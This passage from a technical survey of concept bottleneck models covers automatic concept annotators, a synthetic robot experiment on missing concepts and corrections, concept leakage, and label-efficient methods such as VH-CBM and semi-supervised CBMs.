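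Post-hoc CBMs can borrow correctly labelled concepts from another dataset, but the table shows that this can fail when the images look different. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a linear classifier to tell from the backbone's features whether an image comes from the borrowed dataset or from the task. If its error rate is e, the estimated divergence is

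d = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, so d is 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. A result from earlier work on adapting models to new data then limits the concept error on the task:

task error ≤ error on the borrowed data + d/2 + a sampling term + λ.

The sampling term shrinks with more data. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single rule for both datasets. The researchers treat it as negligible because they assume a concept means the same thing in both.

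When d is 2, the limit is at least 1, which tells us nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing possible sources than for guaranteeing that one is good enough. The divergence was a good guide for such comparisons on Elements, where its correlation with the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9 across pairs of the four kinds of training image.

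In a similar test with bird photographs and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85, but two features of the design weaken this evidence. The researchers matched "upperparts" in the bird data to "body" in Broden, which is a different concept, so λ may not be negligible. They also took the positive examples of a concept from the source dataset and the negative ones from the target dataset. When the datasets differ, a concept layer can separate the examples by dataset without learning the concept. This becomes more likely as the datasets become easier to tell apart, which would itself produce a correlation between divergence and error.

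### Unusual images and older annotators

The worst failures occurred on artificial images, which look little like the pictures CLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on, so the 4% result does not predict performance on photographs of birds or furniture.

Unfamiliar images also occur in practice, though. Debole and colleagues tested the same kinds of CBM on photographs of skin lesions, with seven types of lesion as the concepts. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.57 for LaBo, 0.56 for the label-free CBM and 0.50, which is chance level, for VLG-CBM. A CBM trained on the expert labels reached 0.91. A hospital that relied on these automatic labels would get explanations that use medical terms but contain almost no information about the lesion.

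For face images, some mismatches between the automatic and human labels may not be annotation errors, because people also disagree about concepts such as "attractive" and "big lips". A perfect match with the human labels is therefore neither possible nor necessary. This matters less for "eyeglasses" or "wearing hat".

The annotators are also small or old by current standards. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* leaves larger models to future work because labelling every concept in every image with them would take much more computation. Better models may well give better labels, as DINOv3's higher score than CLIP's on Elements suggests.

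An annotator with high average accuracy can still distort a concept in a CBM if its errors follow a pattern. For example, it might get 95% of labels right but miss black wings whenever the bird is in shadow.

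## A controlled test with one concept missing

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of a missing concept using pictures of robots. They wrote the rule that determines each robot's type, so they could leave one concept out and trace the resulting mistakes. The audits of automatic labels couldn't measure this effect because they kept each dataset's concept list fixed.

### Glorps and Drents

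The task is to classify each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The robots differ in nine features with two values each, such as a round or square head. Two of these features, feet and hands, also have subtypes. Pointy and flat feet have five subtypes each, and hands have six in all, which makes 7,680 possible robots. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and their colours carry no information about the class.

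Each robot has a score, s:

s = 6n + 8·(pointy feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5.

Here n is the number of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Each term in brackets is 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2s), so Glorp is more likely when the score is positive and Drent is more likely when it is negative. Few robots are borderline, and a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

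Suppose a robot has a round head and antennae but none of the other features in the formula. With flat feet it scores −4.5 and is almost certainly a Drent, while with pointy feet it scores 3.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Under this rule, changing the foot shape changes which type is more likely for about 47% of robots.

The training images show only six of the ten foot subtypes, while the test images show all ten equally often. So 40% of the test robots have feet that don't appear in the training images, such as L-shaped flat ones or three-sided pointy ones.

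### Five concept lists

| List | Source of the concepts | Source of the labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The labelling rule | Known values | 7 |
| Discovered | What annotators would list from the training robots | Known values | 12 |
| Machine-labelled | Same as discovered | CLIP | 12 |
| LLM-written | The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automatic | 12 |
| CLIP words | Single words ranked by CLIP | Automatic | 12 |

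The oracle list has one concept that covers pointy feet of every subtype. The discovered list replaces it with six concepts, one for each subtype in the training images. If a robot has feet of a subtype that wasn't in those images, all six concepts are correctly false, so their values don't distinguish pointy feet from flat ones.

Because the rule is known, one can calculate the best accuracy each list allows. The true values of the oracle concepts allow at most about 93%, because even this list omits elbows. The discovered list also allows 93% for familiar feet but only 77% for unfamiliar ones, which gives about 87% overall.

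### The cost of the missing foot shape

Skirzyński and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and two other designs, ProbCBM and ECBM. They also trained a black-box network without concepts, which reached 88%.

The researchers corrected a robot's concepts only if the correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the predicted type, according to the model's concept probabilities. For example, if the model gives "knees" a probability of 0.5 and its prediction would change only if the robot had no knees, the chance of a change is 50%, so the robot qualifies. For qualifying robots, they corrected up to one concept, up to three, or all of them. They left the other robots' predictions unchanged.

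The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs, when the corrections use true values.

| Model | Oracle: before | Oracle: up to one | Oracle: all | Discovered: before | Discovered: up to one | Discovered: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
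| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

The corrected CBM beats the black box by about four points with the oracle list, but with the discovered list it remains about two points behind, even after the researchers have corrected every concept.

Robots with unfamiliar feet account for nearly all of this difference. With the discovered list, the corrected CBM classifies 77% of them correctly and 92% of the rest. With the oracle list, the figures are 91% and 93%. The 77% is also the highest accuracy possible on these robots with the discovered list, so a better label predictor couldn't raise it without information from outside the concepts.

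### Knees, and who corrects them

Most of the CBM's improvement with the oracle list comes from the first correction, and "knees" is the concept that most often needs correcting. Knees are so hard to see at this resolution that the concept predictor does no better than chance. The label predictor learned from true values that knees matter, so before any correction it gives weight to a prediction that is effectively random.

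Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by forbidding a negative weight on "knees", so training set the weight to zero. Before corrections, the constrained CBM was more accurate than the unconstrained one. Correcting every concept raised the constrained CBM's accuracy by only one or two points and the unconstrained CBM's by about eight, which left the unconstrained CBM more accurate. Part of the benefit of correcting concepts therefore comes from undoing the harm done by a concept the model can't detect. A designer who expects no corrections would do better to drop that concept.

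The same concept, knees, explains why two equally accurate sources of corrections can differ in usefulness. Besides correcting concepts with their true values, the researchers used answers from a simulated expert, who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given a larger version of each image. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on knees. Across the oracle and discovered lists, the expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the gain it got from true values, and the language model's gave it 11%.

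The researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and left their other answers unchanged. With the oracle list and up to one correction per robot, the expert's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0%, and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore less informative than its accuracy on the concepts that the bottleneck model gets wrong.

More corrections from an imperfect expert can also lower accuracy. With the oracle list, accuracy fell from 88.6% when the expert made up to one correction per robot to 86.0% when the expert answered for every concept. The concept predictors were probably right more than 80% of the time on parts that are easy to see, so the expert replaced some correct values with wrong ones.

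### Why richer models don't fill the gap

The other three designs can use information from the image that isn't on the list, so they could in principle recover the missing foot shape. When they used the discovered list, none of them outperformed the black box.

In the CEM, the information is present but mostly unusable. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two versions of a linear probe to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the CEM's six foot vectors. They trained one on robots with unfamiliar feet and the other on the original training robots, and tested both on robots with unfamiliar feet. The table gives the results for four training runs and the CEM's task accuracy before corrections, all in percent.

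| Run | Probe trained on unfamiliar feet | Probe trained on familiar feet | CEM, familiar feet | CEM, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 29.6 | 89.9 | 73.9 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 91.1 | 71.2 |

The first probe identifies the foot shape almost every time, so the vectors contain that information. But the CEM's label predictor, like the second probe, was trained only on familiar feet, and the vectors encode unfamiliar feet differently. In run 3, the second probe usually mistakes pointy feet for flat ones and vice versa. In runs 2 to 4, the CEM's accuracy on unfamiliar feet is below the 77% possible without knowing the foot shape, so the extra information gave no overall benefit.

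*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found a similar problem on noisy photographs, where CEMs did much worse than on clean ones even with every concept corrected. It proposes MixCEM, which multiplies the image-specific part of each concept's vector by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, so this part shrinks as uncertainty rises. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts, MixCEMs with corrected concepts beat CEMs by up to about 48 points. MixCEM could stop misleading information about an unfamiliar foot from reaching the label predictor, but it couldn't supply the missing information about whether the foot is pointy.

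ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that the model's uncertainty rises when something hides the relevant part of a photograph, which helps users choose what to correct. On the robots, however, the correction adds little. It replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training fits these two vectors to the concept predictor. Since that predictor can't recognise knees, the two vectors for "knees" are nearly identical. Correcting the concept therefore removes information from the image and adds almost none.

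*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECBM. Its three networks measure how well the image fits the answer, how well the image fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit the answer. ECBM predicts by searching for the concepts and answer that fit best overall. Xu and colleagues wanted correcting "yellow breast" to also improve the prediction for "yellow belly".

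In the robot experiments, ECBM bases its answer almost entirely on the image until someone corrects a concept, and entirely on the concepts afterwards. The first correction can lower accuracy because the model switches to concept values that are mostly still uncorrected.

ECBM also uses the same encoding of the image to predict the concepts and the type. When Skirzyński and colleagues removed the concept terms from its training loss, its accuracy with the discovered list rose by about eight points. They conclude that learning incomplete concepts makes the encoding less informative. Incompleteness can't be the whole explanation, because ECBM reached 83.8% before corrections with the same 12 concepts labelled by CLIP, compared with 74.0% with correct labels. The lower accuracy with correct labels may come from learning to separate the familiar foot subtypes accurately.

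### Larger gaps and partial corrections

The robot test compares only two lists with correct labels. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, which varied more widely in how much information they left out. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average task loss above its value before any correction. Harm was more common and more severe with lists that left out more information.

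Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss on average. Adding the full-correction loss from Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage fixed this, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each harmful step,

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small even without the penalty, so the 91.2% figure overstates the problem on this dataset.

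They also prove that sufficiency and localisation, co-author Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, don't guarantee that corrections help. In the proof, sufficiency holds only approximately, and the harm can be arbitrarily large because it is a squared error on an outcome with no upper limit. In practice, a label predictor learns to use particular combinations of concept scores and unlabelled units, and correcting one score without changing the rest can create a combination that did not occur in training.

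### When true values make predictions worse

With automatic concepts, even perfect corrections made the CBM less accurate. The table gives the CBM's accuracy in percent, using a label-free CBM for the three automatic lists.

| List | Before | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| LLM-written | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
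| CLIP words | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

The first two lists contain the same concepts, so the difference in their results comes from the labels and how the models use them. After full correction, the machine-labelled CBM was only slightly better than a coin toss. The CEM stayed at about 84.8% on the machine-labelled list, mainly because only about 5% of robots qualified for correction.

To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own concept predictions. If the score for "antennae" meant "probably present", they entered "present". In a label-free CBM, entering "present" replaces the score with the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores, and entering "absent" replaces it with the 5th. This keeps the model's prediction about whether antennae are present but discards the exact score.

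This lowered the machine-labelled CBM's accuracy on the affected robots by an average of 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when true values were used. The discovered-list CBM lost no accuracy with its own answers and gained 27.7 points with the true ones. Most of the machine-labelled CBM's loss therefore occurs without any change in its yes-or-no answers, which suggests that the exact scores carried extra information about the type. Some of the loss may instead occur because the final layer was trained on few examples in which every score was very high or very low.

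The CBM lost 7.8 points on the LLM-written list and 5.2 on the CLIP words, whether it used its own answers or the true values. The losses may be identical because the reference labels for these lists also come from CLIP, so that the corrections changed almost no answers. The machine-labelled list is the clearer test, because its concepts are body parts with known values.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from true concept values. By this definition, the machine-labelled CBM would have zero leakage because its 71.9% accuracy is well below the 87% that its concepts allow, but a model can perform badly and still depend on leaked information.

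### Skin lesions and birds

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for CBMs trained on human labels and for label-free CBMs.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Before | Up to one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Clinicians | 69.0 | 72.5 | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | Label-free | 69.7 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| Birds, 25 species | Human | 39.6 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
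| Birds, 25 species | Label-free | 84.8 | 83.6 | 44.5 |

The skin-lesion models start almost equally accurate, but only the one trained on clinicians' labels benefits from corrections. The bird result shows a larger effect but is less certain, because it comes from a single training run on about 1,400 photographs, with the noisy labels that workers gave each photograph. Correcting up to ten concepts lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy only to 83.3%, so the collapse occurs when someone replaces many scores at once.

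Corrections to automatic concepts can add to the scores instead of replacing them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes adding a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present. This raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet. Adding to a score preserves the differences between images, including any leaked information, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest. If the labels depend on the class, the additions could also reveal the class.

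### What robots can and can't show

Because the rule is known, researchers can separate the effect of a missing concept from that of wrong labels or a poor label predictor, which they can rarely do with real photographs.

The size of the loss depends on the researchers' choices, such as showing unfamiliar feet on 40% of test robots. Under a second rule, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. The fully corrected CBM then reached 97.3% with the oracle list and 94.1% with the discovered one, a gap of about three points instead of six. We also can't learn from the robots how often experts' lists have such gaps, or whether real experts make mistakes as evenly as the simulated one does. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower on real data, but they expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it.

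Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) ran a more lifelike controlled test in *SUB*. They generated 38,400 bird images covering 33 bird classes and 45 concepts, and in each image they swapped one of the bird's attributes for another. CBMs struggled to identify the right concepts in these images.

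## A small budget of expert labels

On the robots and the skin lesions, corrections helped CBMs trained on correct labels but not those trained on labels from CLIP. Few projects can afford a correct label for every concept in every image, so several groups have tested how much a small number of correct labels helps.

Debole and colleagues propose a compromise called VH-CBM (Vision-plus-Human-guided CBM). People label the concepts in a few hundred images, a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends those labels to the other images, and a linear layer predicts the answer from the resulting concept scores.

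### From three labelled photographs to the rest

A vision-language model may be bad at scoring how well an image matches the phrase "black wings" and still place images of similar birds close together in its embedding space. VH-CBM uses only the image embeddings from the model, so it doesn't need a text encoder and also works with DINOv3.

Suppose the embedding of a photograph is a single number, z. An ornithologist has labelled three photographs. The one at z = 0 shows black wings (y = 1), and those at 3 and 4 do not (y = −1). The Gaussian process measures the similarity of two photographs as

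k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2),

which is 1 for the same position, 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. For a new photograph, the expected score and its variance are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and σ²(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z).

K contains the similarities among the three labelled photographs, and k(z) contains their similarities to the new one. The weights K⁻¹y are (1.01, −0.64, −0.61). The photographs at 3 and 4 get smaller weights because they are close together and therefore partly redundant. For a new photograph at 0.5, the score is 1.01 × 0.88 − 0.64 × 0.04 − 0.61 × 0.002 ≈ 0.86.

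| Position of the new photograph | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, near the black-winged bird | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 1.5, halfway between opposite labels | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 3.5, between two matching labels | −1.10 | 0.17 |
| 9, far from every label | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A linear classifier would give its highest confidence to the photograph at 9, because that photograph is furthest from the boundary. The Gaussian process's prediction returns to the prior there, with full uncertainty.

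The real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Training also fits the starting assumption and the distance over which similarity fades. For a concept with mutually exclusive values, such as colour, VH-CBM uses one process per value and a softmax, so a higher probability of red means a lower probability of blue. The linear layer then trains on every image that has a task label.

### What 340 labelled images buy

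Debole and colleagues started with 40 randomly chosen images and added five batches of labels, each equivalent to 60 fully labelled images. No experts took part, since the datasets already contained the labels.

For faces, 1% of the 25,000 training photographs is 250. Labelling 39 concepts in each of them takes 9,750 judgements, compared with 975,000 for the whole training set. At five seconds per judgement, that is under 14 hours of work instead of about 1,350. The full budget of 340 photographs takes 13,260 judgements.

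Each cell in the table shows the F1 score for concepts, the calibration error and the F1 score for the task. Each percentage is 340 images as a share of all the training images. The first row shows the best result on each measure among LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM.

| Model | Shapes3d (0.71%) | Faces (1.4%) | Skin lesions (4.8%) | Birds (7.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with automatic labels | 0.57 / 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.40 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.14 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.21 / 0.67 |
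| CBM, 340 images | 0.77 / 0.39 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.31 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.32 / 0.63 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.02 / 0.80 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 / 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.02 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.02 / 0.88 |
| CBM, all images | 0.99 / 0.38 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.32 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.32 / 0.69 |

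VH-CBM predicts concepts better than every model with automatic labels on all four datasets. On Shapes3d and faces, it is still well behind the fully annotated CBM. Its face concepts are also less cleanly separated, with a disentanglement of 0.40 to 0.43, compared with 0.75 for the fully annotated CBM.

Part of VH-CBM's lead over the CBM trained on 340 images comes from the embedding. A linear probe on the same embeddings is a fairer comparison. VH-CBM predicted concepts better than the probe in six of eight combinations of dataset and embedding, but in only four by the end when both used randomly chosen labels. The Gaussian process therefore helps most when labels are very scarce.

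VH-CBM has a clearer advantage in calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the concepts it gives a probability of 0.7 are present, for example. The calibration error is calculated by sorting the predictions by score, keeping a running total of the differences between outcomes and scores, and taking the range of that total. Linear probes on CLIP embeddings had an error of 0.02 on Shapes3d, 0.28 on faces, 0.07 on skin lesions and 0.23 on birds, while VH-CBM's error stayed between 0.02 and 0.04.

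The fully annotated CBM's error of 0.38 on Shapes3d looks wrong. A model that gets nearly every concept right could have such an error only if it gave absent concepts an average score of around 0.44, just below the usual threshold. Training normally pushes those scores towards zero, so the problem may lie in how the researchers converted the scores into probabilities.

On faces, VH-CBM identifies gender better than the fully annotated CBM. The earlier audit found leakage in the fully annotated CBM's scores, so VH-CBM's scores very probably leak too. Debole and colleagues did not measure leakage.

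The 7% label budget in the bird result saves less work than it appears to. Labelling 112 concepts in 340 photographs takes 38,080 judgements, while a table with one row per species has only 22,400 entries. If the labels are the usual species-level ones, a model can also get them right by recognising the species. A random sample of 340 photographs would include about 82% of the 200 species, so most birds would belong to a species that has a labelled photograph.

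### Choosing what to label

One way to save labels is to use standard deviations, like those in the example, to ask about uncertain cases first. For each batch of face labels, VH-CBM draws 95 photographs with a total of 3,705 concept values and requests labels for the 2,340 most uncertain values. This takes as many judgements as labelling 60 photographs in full.

Compared with random choice, choosing by uncertainty raised the concept F1 score by only one to three points on every dataset with CLIP embeddings. With DINOv3, it made no difference on birds and lowered the score by two to four points on the other datasets.

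Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. Their model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using ten concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, labelled by GPT-4o. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance hardly improved on choosing at random. Concept accuracy rose fastest when they chose labels by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

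For example, suppose two plausible versions of a model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the first answer is more helpful. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero. The average prediction is equally uncertain in both cases, but a label would help to decide between the versions only in the first. The better concept labels did not improve predictions of which answer people would prefer.

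Savings can be much larger when the data are repetitive. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play five simple games using concepts such as whether a door is open. They trained several concept predictors and requested labels for the screens on which the predictors disagreed most. With 300 to 5,000 labelled screens per game, the agents scored about as well as agents trained with 1 to 15 million. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so most of those millions of labels were probably redundant. When the team stopped selecting screens by disagreement, which they tested in four of the games, the reward fell by 1% to 41% of the maximum.

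Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed in a different way, by training on random subsets of the bird concepts, but nobody can inspect or correct the concepts left out.

### Learning from the unlabelled images

Semi-supervised methods train on labelled and unlabelled images together. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start from a concept embedding model and give each unlabelled image a weighted average of the concept labels of its nearest labelled neighbours. If the two nearest neighbours are a bird with black wings at a distance of 0.1 and a bird without them at 0.3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the new label for "black wings" is 0.75. They get a second set of labels by comparing each concept's vector with every region of the image, and train the model to bring the two sets closer together.

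The table gives concept accuracy and task accuracy in percent. In the last column, an ordinary concept embedding model (CEM) has all the labels.

| Dataset | One image per class | 10% of images | 20% of images | CEM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 89.0 / 66.7 | 90.9 / 67.7 | 92.1 / 70.1 | 96.4 / 79.8 |
| Animals | 85.1 / 89.0 | 96.5 / 89.8 | 96.8 / 90.4 | 95.9 / 87.0 |
| Blood cells | 91.5 / 99.1 | 94.0 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 95.3 / 99.7 |
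| Skin lesions | 66.6 / 66.8 | 73.7 / 70.1 | 76.5 / 74.6 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

The last two rows, blood cells and skin lesions, are the better test because their labels vary within a class. On these, 20% of the labels still gave nearly the full concept accuracy. The animal labels, and usually the bird labels, are the same for every image of a species, so one labelled image per species is enough to label the rest. The method already has every training image's species, so looking the labels up would be simpler and more accurate than estimating them from neighbours.

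Labels copied from neighbours contributed less to concept accuracy than labels based on image regions. With 10% of the images labelled, removing the copied labels lowered concept accuracy by 3.6 points on skin lesions and by about one point on blood cells, but raised it slightly on birds. Removing the region-based labels lowered it by 10 to 33 points.

The choice of neighbours also depends on the features used to find them. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that features learned from everyday photographs transfer poorly to medical images. Its method, HyperCBM, adapts the features to medical images before using them to find neighbours.

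Task accuracy can be a poor measure of how much a model has learned from its concept labels. Hu and colleagues also gave the copied labels to an ordinary CBM and to a CEM. With one labelled photograph per species, both had a concept accuracy of about 83%, but the CBM identified 5.5% of the birds and the CEM 59.4%. About 80% of the bird labels are "absent", so a model that marked every concept absent would have nearly the same concept accuracy. The CEM probably used other information in its vectors to identify most of the birds it got right.

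Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, found the same pattern without copied labels. When they kept 10% of the bird labels, an ordinary CBM's task accuracy fell from 65.3% to 10.4%, while its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.5%. Task accuracy fell less for a CEM, from 68.8% to 59.4%, and for their own model, a CBM trained to organise its internal features into coherent groups, from 68.7% to 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

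### Correcting CLIP with a few labels

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) add a learned linear correction to CLIP's concept scores. One loss fits the corrected scores to the available labels, and a contrastive loss makes the scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after |
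|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 9 (30%) | 24.4 → 63.5 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 8 (0.1%) | 58.9 → 77.5 | 95.6 → 98.5 |
| Animals | 10 (1.4%) | 49.0 → 81.1 | 90.1 → 93.2 |

These concept accuracies aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. Random guessing would answer about half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so a score of 24.4% must come from a stricter measure. The bird budget isn't small, since labelling 312 attributes in nine photographs of each of 200 species takes about 560,000 judgements.

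Another drawback of the contrastive loss is that it rewards concept scores that encode the species, although this makes species easier to separate. The loss pushes the scores of two black-winged species apart even though their wings match, and it pulls the scores of males and females of one species together even if they look different.

### Gulls, terns and the missing concepts

In Selvaraj and colleagues' experiments, more labels did not stop the corrected model from confusing California gulls with western gulls, or common terns with Arctic terns. The list lacked concepts that could distinguish the species in each pair, and even the averaged human labels for the two were almost the same.

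The researchers found the gap by counting the model's mistakes on the test photographs. They then added 128 phrases from LaBo, 32 for each of the four species, and retrained the final layer. Mistakes on these species fell from 66 to 36 out of 119 photographs, and overall accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.57%. The model classified about 65 more photographs correctly, so more than half of the gain came from other species, perhaps because of the retraining. The new phrases had CLIP scores but no human labels, so some of the improvement may be leakage.

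Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a complete concept list from the start. VH-CBM also needs its list in advance, and its uncertainty doesn't reveal missing concepts. If two species differ only in eye colour and the list covers only wings and tails, the Gaussian processes can still predict every listed concept in every photograph with certainty. The model would then request no more labels, and it could never request one for eye colour.
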